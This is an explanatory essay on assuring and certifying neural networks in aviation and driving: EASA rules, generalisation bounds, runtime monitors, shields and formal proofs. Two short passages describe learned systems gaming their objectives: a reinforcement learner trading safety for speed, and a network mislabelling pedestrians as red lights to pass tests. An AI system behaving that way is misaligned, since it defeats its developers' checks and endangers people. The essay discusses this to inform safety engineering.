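The landing system uses one forward-looking camera. A neural network finds runways in the image. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, a second network extracts its geometry from a cropped image. Conventional software converts the geometry into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result over time and shows how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. The system also reports its uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues chose the task partly because 41 per cent of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing.

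Development starts with requirements and an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Daedalean's domain covers hard-surfaced runways in daylight, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. The engineers must also specify the positions and angles from which the aircraft may approach. Such lists leave out some image properties that matter, so developers can add measurements such as brightness and contrast, or use a second learning method to describe the variety in a large collection of unlabelled images.

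A description of the domain partly replaces the detailed requirements used in ordinary software. Engineers can specify the conditions in which a network must recognise a runway, even though they cannot write down how to recognise one. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency calls this description a "proxy" for traceability.

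The data then have to match the domain. Balduzzi and colleagues adapt existing aviation rules on data quality, two of which take on a precise statistical meaning:

- Accuracy means that labelling errors are as small as possible and average out to zero. If the people marking runway corners always click slightly too far left, the network will learn to do the same.
- Completeness means having enough images, sampled independently and in the proportions that the domain implies. A thousand frames from one sunny approach do not count as a thousand samples.

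Before any training, developers fix the measures of error, the designs they will try and the rule for choosing among them. They divide the images into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, compare candidate networks on the validation set, and keep the test set back until they have chosen a network. If the network does poorly, they may collect more data and train again, but they have to control how often they do so, because repeated decisions based on the validation set can fit the network to that set too.

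### What a generalisation bound promises

A network can do perfectly on its training images by memorising them. The engineers need a reason to expect similar results on images it has never seen, which is called generalisation. Statistical learning theory expresses that reason as a bound, which Balduzzi and colleagues write in this form:

```
P( E_out − E_in < ε ) > 1 − δ
```

E_in is the average error on the development data, and E_out is the average error over all inputs the system could meet in its domain. Under the bound, E_out exceeds E_in by less than ε, except with a small probability δ that the development data were misleading.

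The simplest case is a finished network and a fresh test set. If each answer is either right or wrong and the *n* test images are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). With 10,000 images and δ at 1 per cent, ε is about 0.015. If the network gets 1 per cent of the test images wrong, the engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it gets less than about 2.5 per cent wrong across the domain.

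The guarantee weakens when engineers choose among networks. If they try 20 networks on those images and keep the best, the bound must allow for a lucky score from any of the 20, so the 1/δ in the formula becomes 20/δ and ε rises to about 0.02. Training chooses among far more networks, since a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 32 million possibilities. Putting that number in place of 20 gives an ε of about 33, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below roughly 3,300 per cent, which is useless. Theorists have tighter methods, but Balduzzi and colleagues concede that generalisation is a complex topic, particularly for neural networks. A test set that played no part in training or selection is therefore very valuable.

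All these bounds assume that the images in service come from the same distribution as the images in development. If the airport repaints its runway markings in a style that the data never included, the calculation still produces a bound, but that bound no longer applies. Video adds another difficulty, because glare that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured how long errors persist and analysed how the tracking software filters them. Even then, a bound of 2.5 per cent is far from one failure in a billion flight hours, and the safety case must rely on the design of the whole system to make up the difference.

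### From the trained model to the aircraft

After training, the developers evaluate the chosen network on the test set. They study its worst errors and how its output changes when they blur or cover parts of an image. Balduzzi and colleagues made heatmaps for approaches in several sets of images. This use of post-hoc explanation does not require the heatmaps to explain the network fully. Some developers would also try to prove properties of the network mathematically.

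The network then has to be moved from the training computers to the one in the aircraft. The engineers may convert it to a different format or simplify its arithmetic so that it runs fast enough, and either change can alter its outputs. So they test the converted network again and check its running time and memory use. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this move. A final, independent check confirms that the developers used each dataset as planned and that the datasets covered the domain. In flight, another component checks for images unlike the development data, because the guarantees do not hold for them.

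Daedalean flew the system on an experimental Cessna 182 in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues count two flights and eighteen approaches in their summary but chart twenty approaches in the appendix. Conditions on the second flight were difficult, and a 5-millisecond limit on the camera's exposure made its images darker than the view from the cockpit. They conclude that the system performed well and that its failures were well understood.

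This is a developer's assessment of its own product, which was still in its design phase, and about twenty approaches can reveal only fairly common failures. But the project showed that engineers can take a real vision system through every step of the W-shaped process and match the steps to DO-178C's objectives, when learning assurance had previously been mostly a proposal on paper.

### Where the rules stand

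EASA is now turning these ideas into rules. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics, both for AI that assists people and for AI that acts alongside them under their supervision. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses.

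A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Under EASA's terms of reference, it may amend rules on crew licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but on 10 September Ryan described it as still to come.

The joint industry standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also late. A ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, WG-114, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

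The 2025 draft of the standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, the level for major failures, so a developer could not use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. That probably excludes any system that lands an aircraft without a pilot. The committee says the limit protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. Advocates of replacement can fairly point out that even the people writing the standard do not yet propose it for the most dangerous jobs.

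The FAA has sponsored research on a route that could reach higher. The agency and NASA are considering basing an alternative to existing standards on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly and completely stated what the system should do. Correctness means that the system does it under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm. An assessor who complains that the toy network broke its specification at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke is questioning correctness, while a fire engineer who replies that the hold may well be burning is questioning intent.

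Innocuity matters especially for neural networks because engineers cannot trace weights back to requirements as they can with code. They have to argue instead that whatever the network has learned beyond its requirements will do no unacceptable harm.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, test such arguments on a hypothetical network that keeps an aircraft's nose on the centre line after touchdown, using cameras on the nose and each wing. An earlier phase of the work used a level D example, whose failure would have only minor consequences. This time they assume level A, to test the arguments harder. They find the approach promising but say it needs further work. Their report offers a possible structure for a level A case, but it is not FAA policy, and no network has yet been approved based on it.

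### What the first proposal means for symbolic AI

EASA's NPA 2025-07 covers data-driven supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves knowledge-based (symbolic), hybrid, reinforcement learning and generative systems for later. EASA may have chosen this order because most of the applications it was receiving involved learning systems, although its 2024 guidance observed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

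Symbolic AI has reached an earlier stage. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds it and reinforcement learning to the techniques covered, with comments open until 12 August. The summary in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says that EASA separates knowledge-based AI from an ordinary program full of rules. In the ordinary program, people have written each rule into the code. A knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge, and EASA wants separate assurance for that. A vendor's position in Europe therefore depends on how its product works:

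| System | Source of its behaviour | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| The five-line fire alarm | Rules in the code | DO-178C, as now |
| A network that finds runways | Labelled examples | NPA 2025-07, once adopted |
| An alarm that copies the closest past record | Labelled examples | Probably NPA 2025-07 as well |
| An engine that reasons over a knowledge base | Stored knowledge and inference | Draft guidance now, specifications later |
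| A network joined to such an engine | Both | Specifications later |

The third row is a problem for a company such as Intelligent Artifacts. If GAIuS predicts from past records, as the company's descriptions suggest, an assessor would still ask whether the records represent the conditions of use and how often the predictions fail on new cases, even though the system is readable. If EASA classed it as knowledge-based instead, the vendor would have no proposed specifications to meet. EASA can agree conditions for an individual project, so this is not a ban. But a vendor cannot truthfully say that Europe's new rules favour its technology over neural networks.

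### Reliability before explanation

Explanation still has a role in learning assurance. Luuk van Dijk of Daedalean said in Vertical's *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* that engineers have some idea why their networks give the answers they do. Some philosophers go further and deny that explanation is what makes a system worth trusting.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London argues that medical AI should be judged by evidence of how well it performs, even when its decisions cannot be explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked justified their use. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete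 or wrong, so a treatment with a good explanation may still fail. If a hospital rejects a more accurate system because its decisions cannot be explained, patients may be harmed for the sake of an understanding that doctors often lack anyway. London wants each system rigorously tested on the particular task it will perform, rather than trusted on its developer's word.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process behind them is reliable. They list four things that can show this reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The W-shaped process is largely a method for producing the first two. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do with it. For instance,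 an accurate estimate of survival after surgery does not show whether the patient wants the operation.

The main reply is that a system is only ever reliable under particular conditions, and it can score well for a bad reason. The network that recognised horses by the notes printed on the pictures would have passed any test drawn from the same collection, because the test pictures had the notes too. Its generalisation bound would also have been valid. Heatmaps revealed the fault. London could rightly answer that a test in the real setting, with pictures from other sources, would have revealed it too, but somebody would have to suspect the notes, or be lucky, to choose the right pictures. Aspirin is also an easier case, because a tablet stays the same from year to year, while a hospital may replace its scanner and an airline its cameras.

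This reply treats explanation as one of the tools for establishing reliability, but it does not show that a system must be interpretable before anyone may use it. London's argument still holds on that point, though how much it can justify depends on how closely the tests match the conditions of use.

### Waymo's record

Driverless cars now provide the third of Durán and Jongsma's sources, a history of successes and failures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

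The result depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". In an earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them company employees, compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. They adjusted for where in each city the cars drove and for unreported crashes. Because the human drivers included people who were drunk, tired or distracted, the comparison can help show whether the cars make the roads safer, but not whether they drive better than an alert, sober person.

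Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes learned models that combine camera, lidar and radar data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo therefore uses learning for perception and for the driving decisions that Horrocks would govern with written rules. The crash figures cannot be credited to the neural networks alone, however, because they also reflect the sensors, the checks and the company's choice of where to operate.

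On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

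An event as rare as a closed freeway with police cars across it barely affects an average over 270 million miles, so the reply to London has some force here. A person would have understood at once what the patrol cars were doing. But California could act without an explanation of the network. It removed freeways from the conditions in which the cars may drive, and a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety had come from.

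## The case for combining learned and deterministic components

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks each path a neural network proposes before the car acts on it. Many engineers want to use networks this way in safety-critical systems generally. A network perceives the surroundings or proposes an action, and a deterministic component limits what the system may do. If that component works, the system stays safe even when the network is wrong, so nobody has to interpret the network's weights or show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

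Suppose tests show that a network gives a dangerous command about once in 1,000 hours. If a monitor fails on one occasion in a million, and its failures are independent of the network's, a dangerous command gets through about once in a billion hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹). Most objections to combined systems concern the assumption that the failures are independent.

Some companies that sell rule-based AI also argue for combining it with neural networks. In *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement* (Larkin, 2026), a July article in a car industry magazine, the companies Ignite by Forvia Hella and Oxford Semantic Technologies say that knowledge-based AI does not compete with machine learning. Their design divides the work as Horrocks recommends. The networks propose manoeuvres, and Oxford Semantic Technologies' reasoning software, RDFox, checks them. The article gives the companies'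 own account and contains no test results.

Rules added to a neural network do not automatically override its output. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares three ways of combining rules with networks. The table applies this comparison to a car that must always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

| Use of the rule | How it works | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Training penalises commands that break the rule | The network |
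| As a tool | The network can call a program that checks a command | The network, which may skip the check or ignore the result |
| As a gate | A program checks every command before the car acts on it | The checking program |

The middle row describes the way many language models use calculators and solvers. Kong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answered without calling the tool, mistranslated the problem, or discarded a correct result. Only a gate can guarantee that the system follows the rule. Gates differ mainly in what happens after they reject something.

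### A monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted monitor can replace a complex component's output with a safe one. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. As Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) explain in *GURU*, a Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller and a simpler, verified one. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the system nears the edge of its safe range.

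ASTM International, a standards organisation, adapted the idea for aviation in its standard F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. Under the standard, trusted parts surround the complex function and handle the sensor inputs, monitor safety, switch control and recover the aircraft. Developers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on those parts.

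For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry 60 metres ahead, and the neural network controlling its speed commands 24 metres per second. The monitor assumes that the brakes take hold within half a second, including the wait for the next check. After that, the car slows by at least 5 metres per second every second.

```
v = the higher of current speed and commanded speed
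stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5)
if stopping distance < distance to obstacle:
    carry out the network's command
else:
    brake to a stop
```

At 24 metres per second, the stopping distance is 12 + 57.6 = 69.6 metres. The lorry is only 60 metres away, so the monitor overrides the command and brakes. From 20 metres per second, the car needs at most 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the monitor would have allowed a command to stay at that speed. Because the half second includes the wait for the next check, the car can still stop in time if that check rejects the next command.

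The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network, because the calculation would be the same if the commands came from a random number generator. Engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement and test it under DO-178C or its equivalent for cars.

The guarantee depends on the two assumptions. On a wet road, the car might slow by only 3 metres per second every second. It would then need about 77 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, while the monitor would still calculate 50. The engineers could assume the worst road conditions at all times, but the highest speed the monitor allows at 60 metres would fall from about 22 metres per second to about 17.5. The car would often brake unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end collision.

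A runtime assurance system also needs a safe fallback, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. If a monitor flags a vision-based landing system as unreliable, it can command the aircraft to climb away and try again. But if the aircraft is short of fuel, the recovery function has to find the runway and land without using the network. For networks that advise on avoiding other aircraft, researchers have proposed a lookup table as the fallback.

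Grosvenor and colleagues, of the engineering software company MSBAI, find that guidance and research on nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight all put an independent check on what a learned component does. They acknowledge that their sources range from proposed rules to research papers and do not form a single certification scheme. In MSBAI's own system, GURU, learned models propose, a rules engine checks hard limits, and a validated physics simulation makes the final decision. The company reports that GURU raised the share of airflow simulations that ran to a stable result from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent across 100 aircraft shapes it had not seen before. This is evidence that a combined system can be useful, but it does not show whether an aircraft would fly safely.

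### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. A developer can discourage crashes by subtracting points for them, but the program can still trade safety for speed. If fast driving earns 1 extra point per trip and a crash loses 1,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing lowers the average score by only 0.1 points, and the program will learn to drive fast.

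A shield makes the unsafe action unavailable instead. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 metres per second, the lorry is 60 metres ahead, and the learned controller can choose a speed of 16, 20 or 24 metres per second. The stopping distances at those speeds are 33.6, 50 and 69.6 metres. The shield removes 24 because the car could not stop in time, and the learned controller chooses between the other two. The learned controller can still take any action the rule allows, whereas the Simplex monitor gives the braking controller full control of the car.

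*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield can also work during training, when the program is still trying actions more or less at random. This matters if the training involves a real car. For language models, a similar method sets the probability of certain outputs to zero. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making a model's output follow a given grammar.

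A shield has to look beyond the next action, because a harmless action can lead to a position from which every option is dangerous. The stopping-distance rule avoids such positions because the car can always brake. Other situations have no formula this simple. At a junction with traffic from several directions, for example, the shield may have to check many sequences of moves, and Marra and colleagues warn that the computation can grow substantially.

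André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, suggests in *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) first using symbolic methods to describe the physical system, then machine learning to find a good way to control it, and finally symbolic methods again to keep the learned controller within safe limits. One technique he cites, ModelPlex, derives run-time checks from a mathematical model that engineers have already proved safe. The checks can also detect when the real system stops behaving like the model, as a car might on a wet road.

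### Answers that a program can check

The stopping-distance monitor can show that a speed is safe, but not that it is the best speed. For other problems, a program can check that an answer is completely correct. To check a finished Sudoku, it confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original digits are unchanged. Finding the answer can take much longer than checking it.

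Kong and colleagues base their August 2026 position paper on this difference. They argue that developers should add symbolic checking to a neural network when three conditions hold: people can state the rules exactly, checking an answer costs much less than finding one, and breaking a rule is costly. Their design works as follows:

1. A neural network proposes an answer.
2. A verifier checks it against the rules and releases it if it passes.
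3. If it fails, the verifier reports the exact fault, such as two 5s in the third row, and the network tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver finds a valid answer or proves that none exists.

Every answer therefore comes from the solver or has passed the verifier. If both are correct, the system never releases an answer that breaks the rules, however unreliable the network is.

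Most of Kong and colleagues' evidence comes from earlier experiments on Sudoku. SATNet, a network that learns the rules from examples, solved 98.3 per cent of puzzles like those in its training data, which had 31 to 42 given digits. It solved 3.2 per cent of harder puzzles, which had 17 to 34. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 per cent of the harder puzzles by generating 4,096 candidate answers for each and choosing among them. NeurASP uses a network to read the digits and a solver for the rest, and its answers always followed the rules. Kong and colleagues calculate that adding a verifier and solver would also raise AKOrN's score to 100 per cent, because the solver would handle the 10.5 per cent of puzzles that the network gets wrong.

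Sudoku demonstrates the guarantee but gives little reason to use the network. By the paper's figures, a network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a good solver takes about 42 microseconds for the hardest ones, so the solver alone is more than 200 times faster. A network becomes useful when the puzzle must be read from a photograph, or when the search is too hard for a solver alone.

Delivery routing is a better example of a hard search. Kong and colleagues report that, on a test with 100 stops and fixed time windows, established neural methods produced routes that broke the constraints 38.22 per cent of the time. A newer method that repeatedly checks and repairs its routes cut this to 0.03 per cent. Their programming example is weaker, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. In that example, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80 to 91 per cent when it wrote tests for its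 own code and used the results to correct it.

The objection they take most seriously is that larger networks will eventually stop making such mistakes. They cite GPT-5's score of 33 per cent on a set of difficult Sudoku variants, but that model dates from 2025 and its score is little evidence of how its successors will perform. They say a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules less than 1 per cent of the time on a new kind of puzzle, with the test fixed in advance. They also argue, as Tunstall-Pedoe does, that people need to know which answers are wrong, however few there are, and a Sudoku checker can identify a wrong answer in under a microsecond.

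Mathematicians now use this design on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify.

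A failed proof only wastes time, but there is no time for another attempt when a car is approaching a lorry. The car's monitor also has to get the distance to the lorry from a sensor, whereas a proof checker is given the exact statement of the theorem.

### When the monitor relies on the same camera

Suppose the monitor gets this distance from the neural network that processes the camera images, and the network overestimates distances by 15 metres. The car is travelling at 24 metres per second and the lorry is 60 metres away, but the monitor receives a figure of 75. It calculates a stopping distance of 69.6 metres and lets the car continue. Even if the car braked at that moment, it would hit the lorry at nearly 10 metres per second, or about 35 km/h.

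The one-in-a-billion calculation no longer applies, because the error that makes the network drive too fast also makes the monitor approve the speed. In an aircraft, such a design could also violate the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. NeurASP has the same weakness. If its network reads a 3 as an 8, the solver may produce a valid solution to the wrong puzzle.

Rules about distance and speed are fairly easy to check independently with a second sensor of a different kind. Radar, for example, can measure the distance to a large object without recognising it as a lorry, so its errors should have little to do with the camera's. But radar cannot distinguish a police cordon from any other tape, or a runway from a road. Checking rules that depend on recognising something often requires another learned system, which may make the same mistakes.

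Training can also make a network's labels misleading. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its developers check only whether the car stops, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test. The developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for people. The ambulance correctly applies the right rules but does not stop for a pedestrian, because the network labels the pedestrian as a red light.

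This also affects vendors' claims about explanation. Larkin writes that knowledge-based AI lets engineers trace unexpected behaviour directly to the rule involved. In the original car, the trace would lead to the red-light rule when the car had really stopped because of a person in the road. Marra and colleagues accept that such explanations describe the symbolic calculation accurately, but those explanations do not show how the network arrived at its symbols.

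Developers can reduce the problem by training the network on both the labels and the final decision. Somebody then has to label the pedestrians and red lights in the training images, and choose labels that cover everything the rules use.

### Joining proofs about the parts

Even when each part meets its own specification, engineers have to show that the parts work together. In *Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues identify a difficulty they call the embedding gap. People write safety requirements in units such as metres, while networks work with rescaled numbers that have no units. A proof about a car and a proof about its network therefore use different terms, and engineers need a third proof to connect them.

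The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small neural network receives the last two readings and adjusts the car's sideways speed. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

If the previous reading was 0.5 metres and the current one is 1 metre, a car that keeps drifting at the same rate will be at about 1.5 metres at the next step. The prediction is twice the current reading minus the previous one. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's correction must bring the prediction to within 1.25 metres of it. Here, the correction must be between −2.75 and −0.25.

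The complete proof has three parts:

- The car stays on the road if its controller meets the 1.25-metre requirement. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, a proof assistant that suits reasoning about the car and the wind.
- The network meets a matching requirement in its own numbers. They used Marabou, an automatic tool designed for neural networks.
- The requirement in the network's numbers implies the one in metres.

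The embedding gap lies in the last part. The network's developers convert the range from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1, so the network receives 1 metre as 0.625. The limit of −1.25 metres becomes 2.75 in the formula that Marabou checks. A proof assistant such as Agda can handle the conversion but not a large network, and Marabou has the opposite limitation. Engineers often write the requirement separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree. If the conversion contains a mistake, both tools may accept their proofs even though the car can still leave the road.

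Vehicle, the software the paper is named after, lets engineers write the requirement once, in metres, and then produces the versions for training, for Marabou and for Agda. It also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if somebody retrains the network without checking it again.

Daggitt and colleagues describe their car as a toy example. Their approach needs a requirement that people can write down, so it does not yet apply easily to computer vision. It also treats the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, which can make a proof unsound. They have shown that engineers can bridge the gap for a small controller, but they have not yet shown it for a system that has to recognise objects such as lorries.

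Later work tries to make the connection between the parts explicit even where a full proof is impossible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a contract for each component that lists the conditions it needs, such as daylight and a clean lens, and the properties its output should then have. The output should include its uncertainty, and the component should report "unknown" when the conditions aren't met.

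The stopping-distance monitor could use such a contract. If the camera system reports that the lorry is 60 metres away, with an uncertainty of 8 metres, the monitor uses 52 and allows the car to continue at 20 metres per second, because stopping from that speed takes 50 metres. If the uncertainty grows to 15 metres, the monitor uses 45 and brakes. This would have prevented the collision in the earlier example, provided that the system had reported an uncertainty of 15 metres. But that margin is also an estimate from data. If the true distance falls outside it once in every hundred readings, the monitor uses a false figure just as often.

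Zheng and colleagues use contracts to show what tests, proofs and run-time checks still have to establish, not as guarantees in themselves. Marra and colleagues similarly accept guarantees that cover only some components or only stated operating conditions, and they consider it an open research question when these guarantees extend to the whole system.

Chiatti and colleagues offer a way to compare such designs using four principles: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). Each principle is a scale from neural to symbolic. They place AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on these scales, and we can place the car on them too.

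| Principle | AlphaProof | Car with the stopping-distance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: how explicit are the steps? | The proof is explicit, but the choice of steps is not | The monitor's sum is explicit, but the network's command is not |
| Assurances: what enforces the requirements? | Lean checks every proof | The monitor enforces one rule, if the distance is right |
| Interfacing: can people and the system exchange knowledge? | Users can add intermediate results but cannot see why it proposed one | Engineers can change the braking figure but cannot see why the network wanted 24 |
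| Learning: what guides it? | Experience within the rules of logic | Driving data |

The two systems look alike in most rows. The important difference is in the assurances, because Lean needs no sensor to check a proof.

### Software that a network writes and a checker proves

A network can also write a deterministic program before the system goes into service, along with a proof that the program meets a specification. A checker then verifies the proof. Only the program goes into the vehicle, so nobody has to certify the network.

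Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

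The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes, but can't try every input. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired libraries and not to the versions people had been using.

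The proofs cover single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They do not cover faulty hardware, programs that load parts of their code while running, or errors caused by threads interacting. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a more complicated and much more widely used type of processor.

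A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. If a programmer set the cargo-hold alarm's limit to 85 degrees instead of 80, a proof that the alarm never crashes would still hold. Some of Claude's proofs cover more than crashes. According to OpenNET, one shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published specification.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the roughly 850 exceptions were all known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences because it compared the new interpreter with the formal description, not with the standard interpreter.

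In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with these choices, but past software accidents support their argument, since deterministic programs have failed while doing exactly what a mistaken specification required.

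Making proofs easier to produce considerably strengthens the case for deterministic software in functions that people can specify. Under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, developers can already use formal proofs in place of some tests. But nobody can yet write the specification for recognising a runway, so a model that writes proofs cannot replace the vision network. Some researchers are trying to extract readable programs from trained networks. A model could write the stopping-distance monitor and prove it correct today, but engineers would still have to measure how quickly the car brakes on a wet road and choose a sensor for the distance to the lorry.

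## What determinism guarantees and what it does not

The stopping-distance monitor always gives the same answer for the same speeds and distance, but on a wet road that answer can be wrong. Vendors sometimes describe deterministic AI as if repeatability made it reliable. Intelligent Artifacts' *Strategic Leadership to Drive Rapid Expansion of Advanced AI Platform*, for example, calls GAIuS a deterministic platform that "delivers trusted outcomes every time". Determinism can make outcomes repeatable, but people need to know more about a system before they can trust it.

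### Four properties

People debating neural networks often conflate four properties. A system can have any of the first three without the next one listed.

| Property | Meaning | A system that has it but lacks the next |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | The same input and internal state always give the same output | A program that looks for a proof by trying every possible proof, shortest first |
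| Bounded running time | The answer always arrives within a known time | A hash function |
| Predictable behaviour on nearby inputs | People who know the output for one input can tell roughly what a similar input will give | An altimeter that always reads 300 metres too high |
| Correctness | The output is right for the situation | – |

The proof-searching program works through the same list in the same order every time, but if the statement has no proof, it never stops.

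A hash function turns a piece of data into a short code, which programmers use to detect changes in files. SHA-256, a common one, does a fixed amount of work for an input of a given length. It turns the letter "a" into a 64-character code beginning ca978112 and "b" into one beginning 3e23e816, and nobody can guess either code without doing the calculation.

The altimeter is predictable because its reading rises by ten metres whenever the aircraft climbs ten metres, but a pilot who relied on it in cloud could fly into a hill.

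A system can also be correct without being repeatable. If a navigation program chooses at random between two equally short routes, both answers are right, although the program is harder to test.

### Fixed weights give a fixed function

A neural network with fixed weights is deterministic in exact arithmetic. The toy fire alarm only subtracts, adds and compares, and chance plays no part in any of these steps. A larger network has more layers, but each layer still turns one list of numbers into exactly one other list, and the next layer starts from that:

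```
output = layer3( layer2( layer1( input ) ) )
```

A requirement for determinism therefore does not exclude neural networks, and people on both sides of the dispute accept this. Luuk van Dijk of Daedalean told Aviation Today (2020) that worrying about non-determinism was "a bit of a red herring", and that developers should worry about whether their data represent the real world. Literal Labs, which sells logic-based models as an alternative to neural networks, agrees in *Deterministic AI* that a network with locked weights will produce the same output every time for the same input, but objects that the reason for the output may still be unclear.

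Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that give different outputs for some inputs, although each finished network is deterministic. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Security and Cyber Security Systems*, Rudd-Orthner (2022) replaced the random starting weights with a fixed pattern to make training repeatable. On one set of colour images, accuracy after the first pass through the data also rose, from 29 to 67 per cent. Repeatable training helps an auditor rebuild a network and check that it matches the one in the product.

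### Why the same question gets different answers

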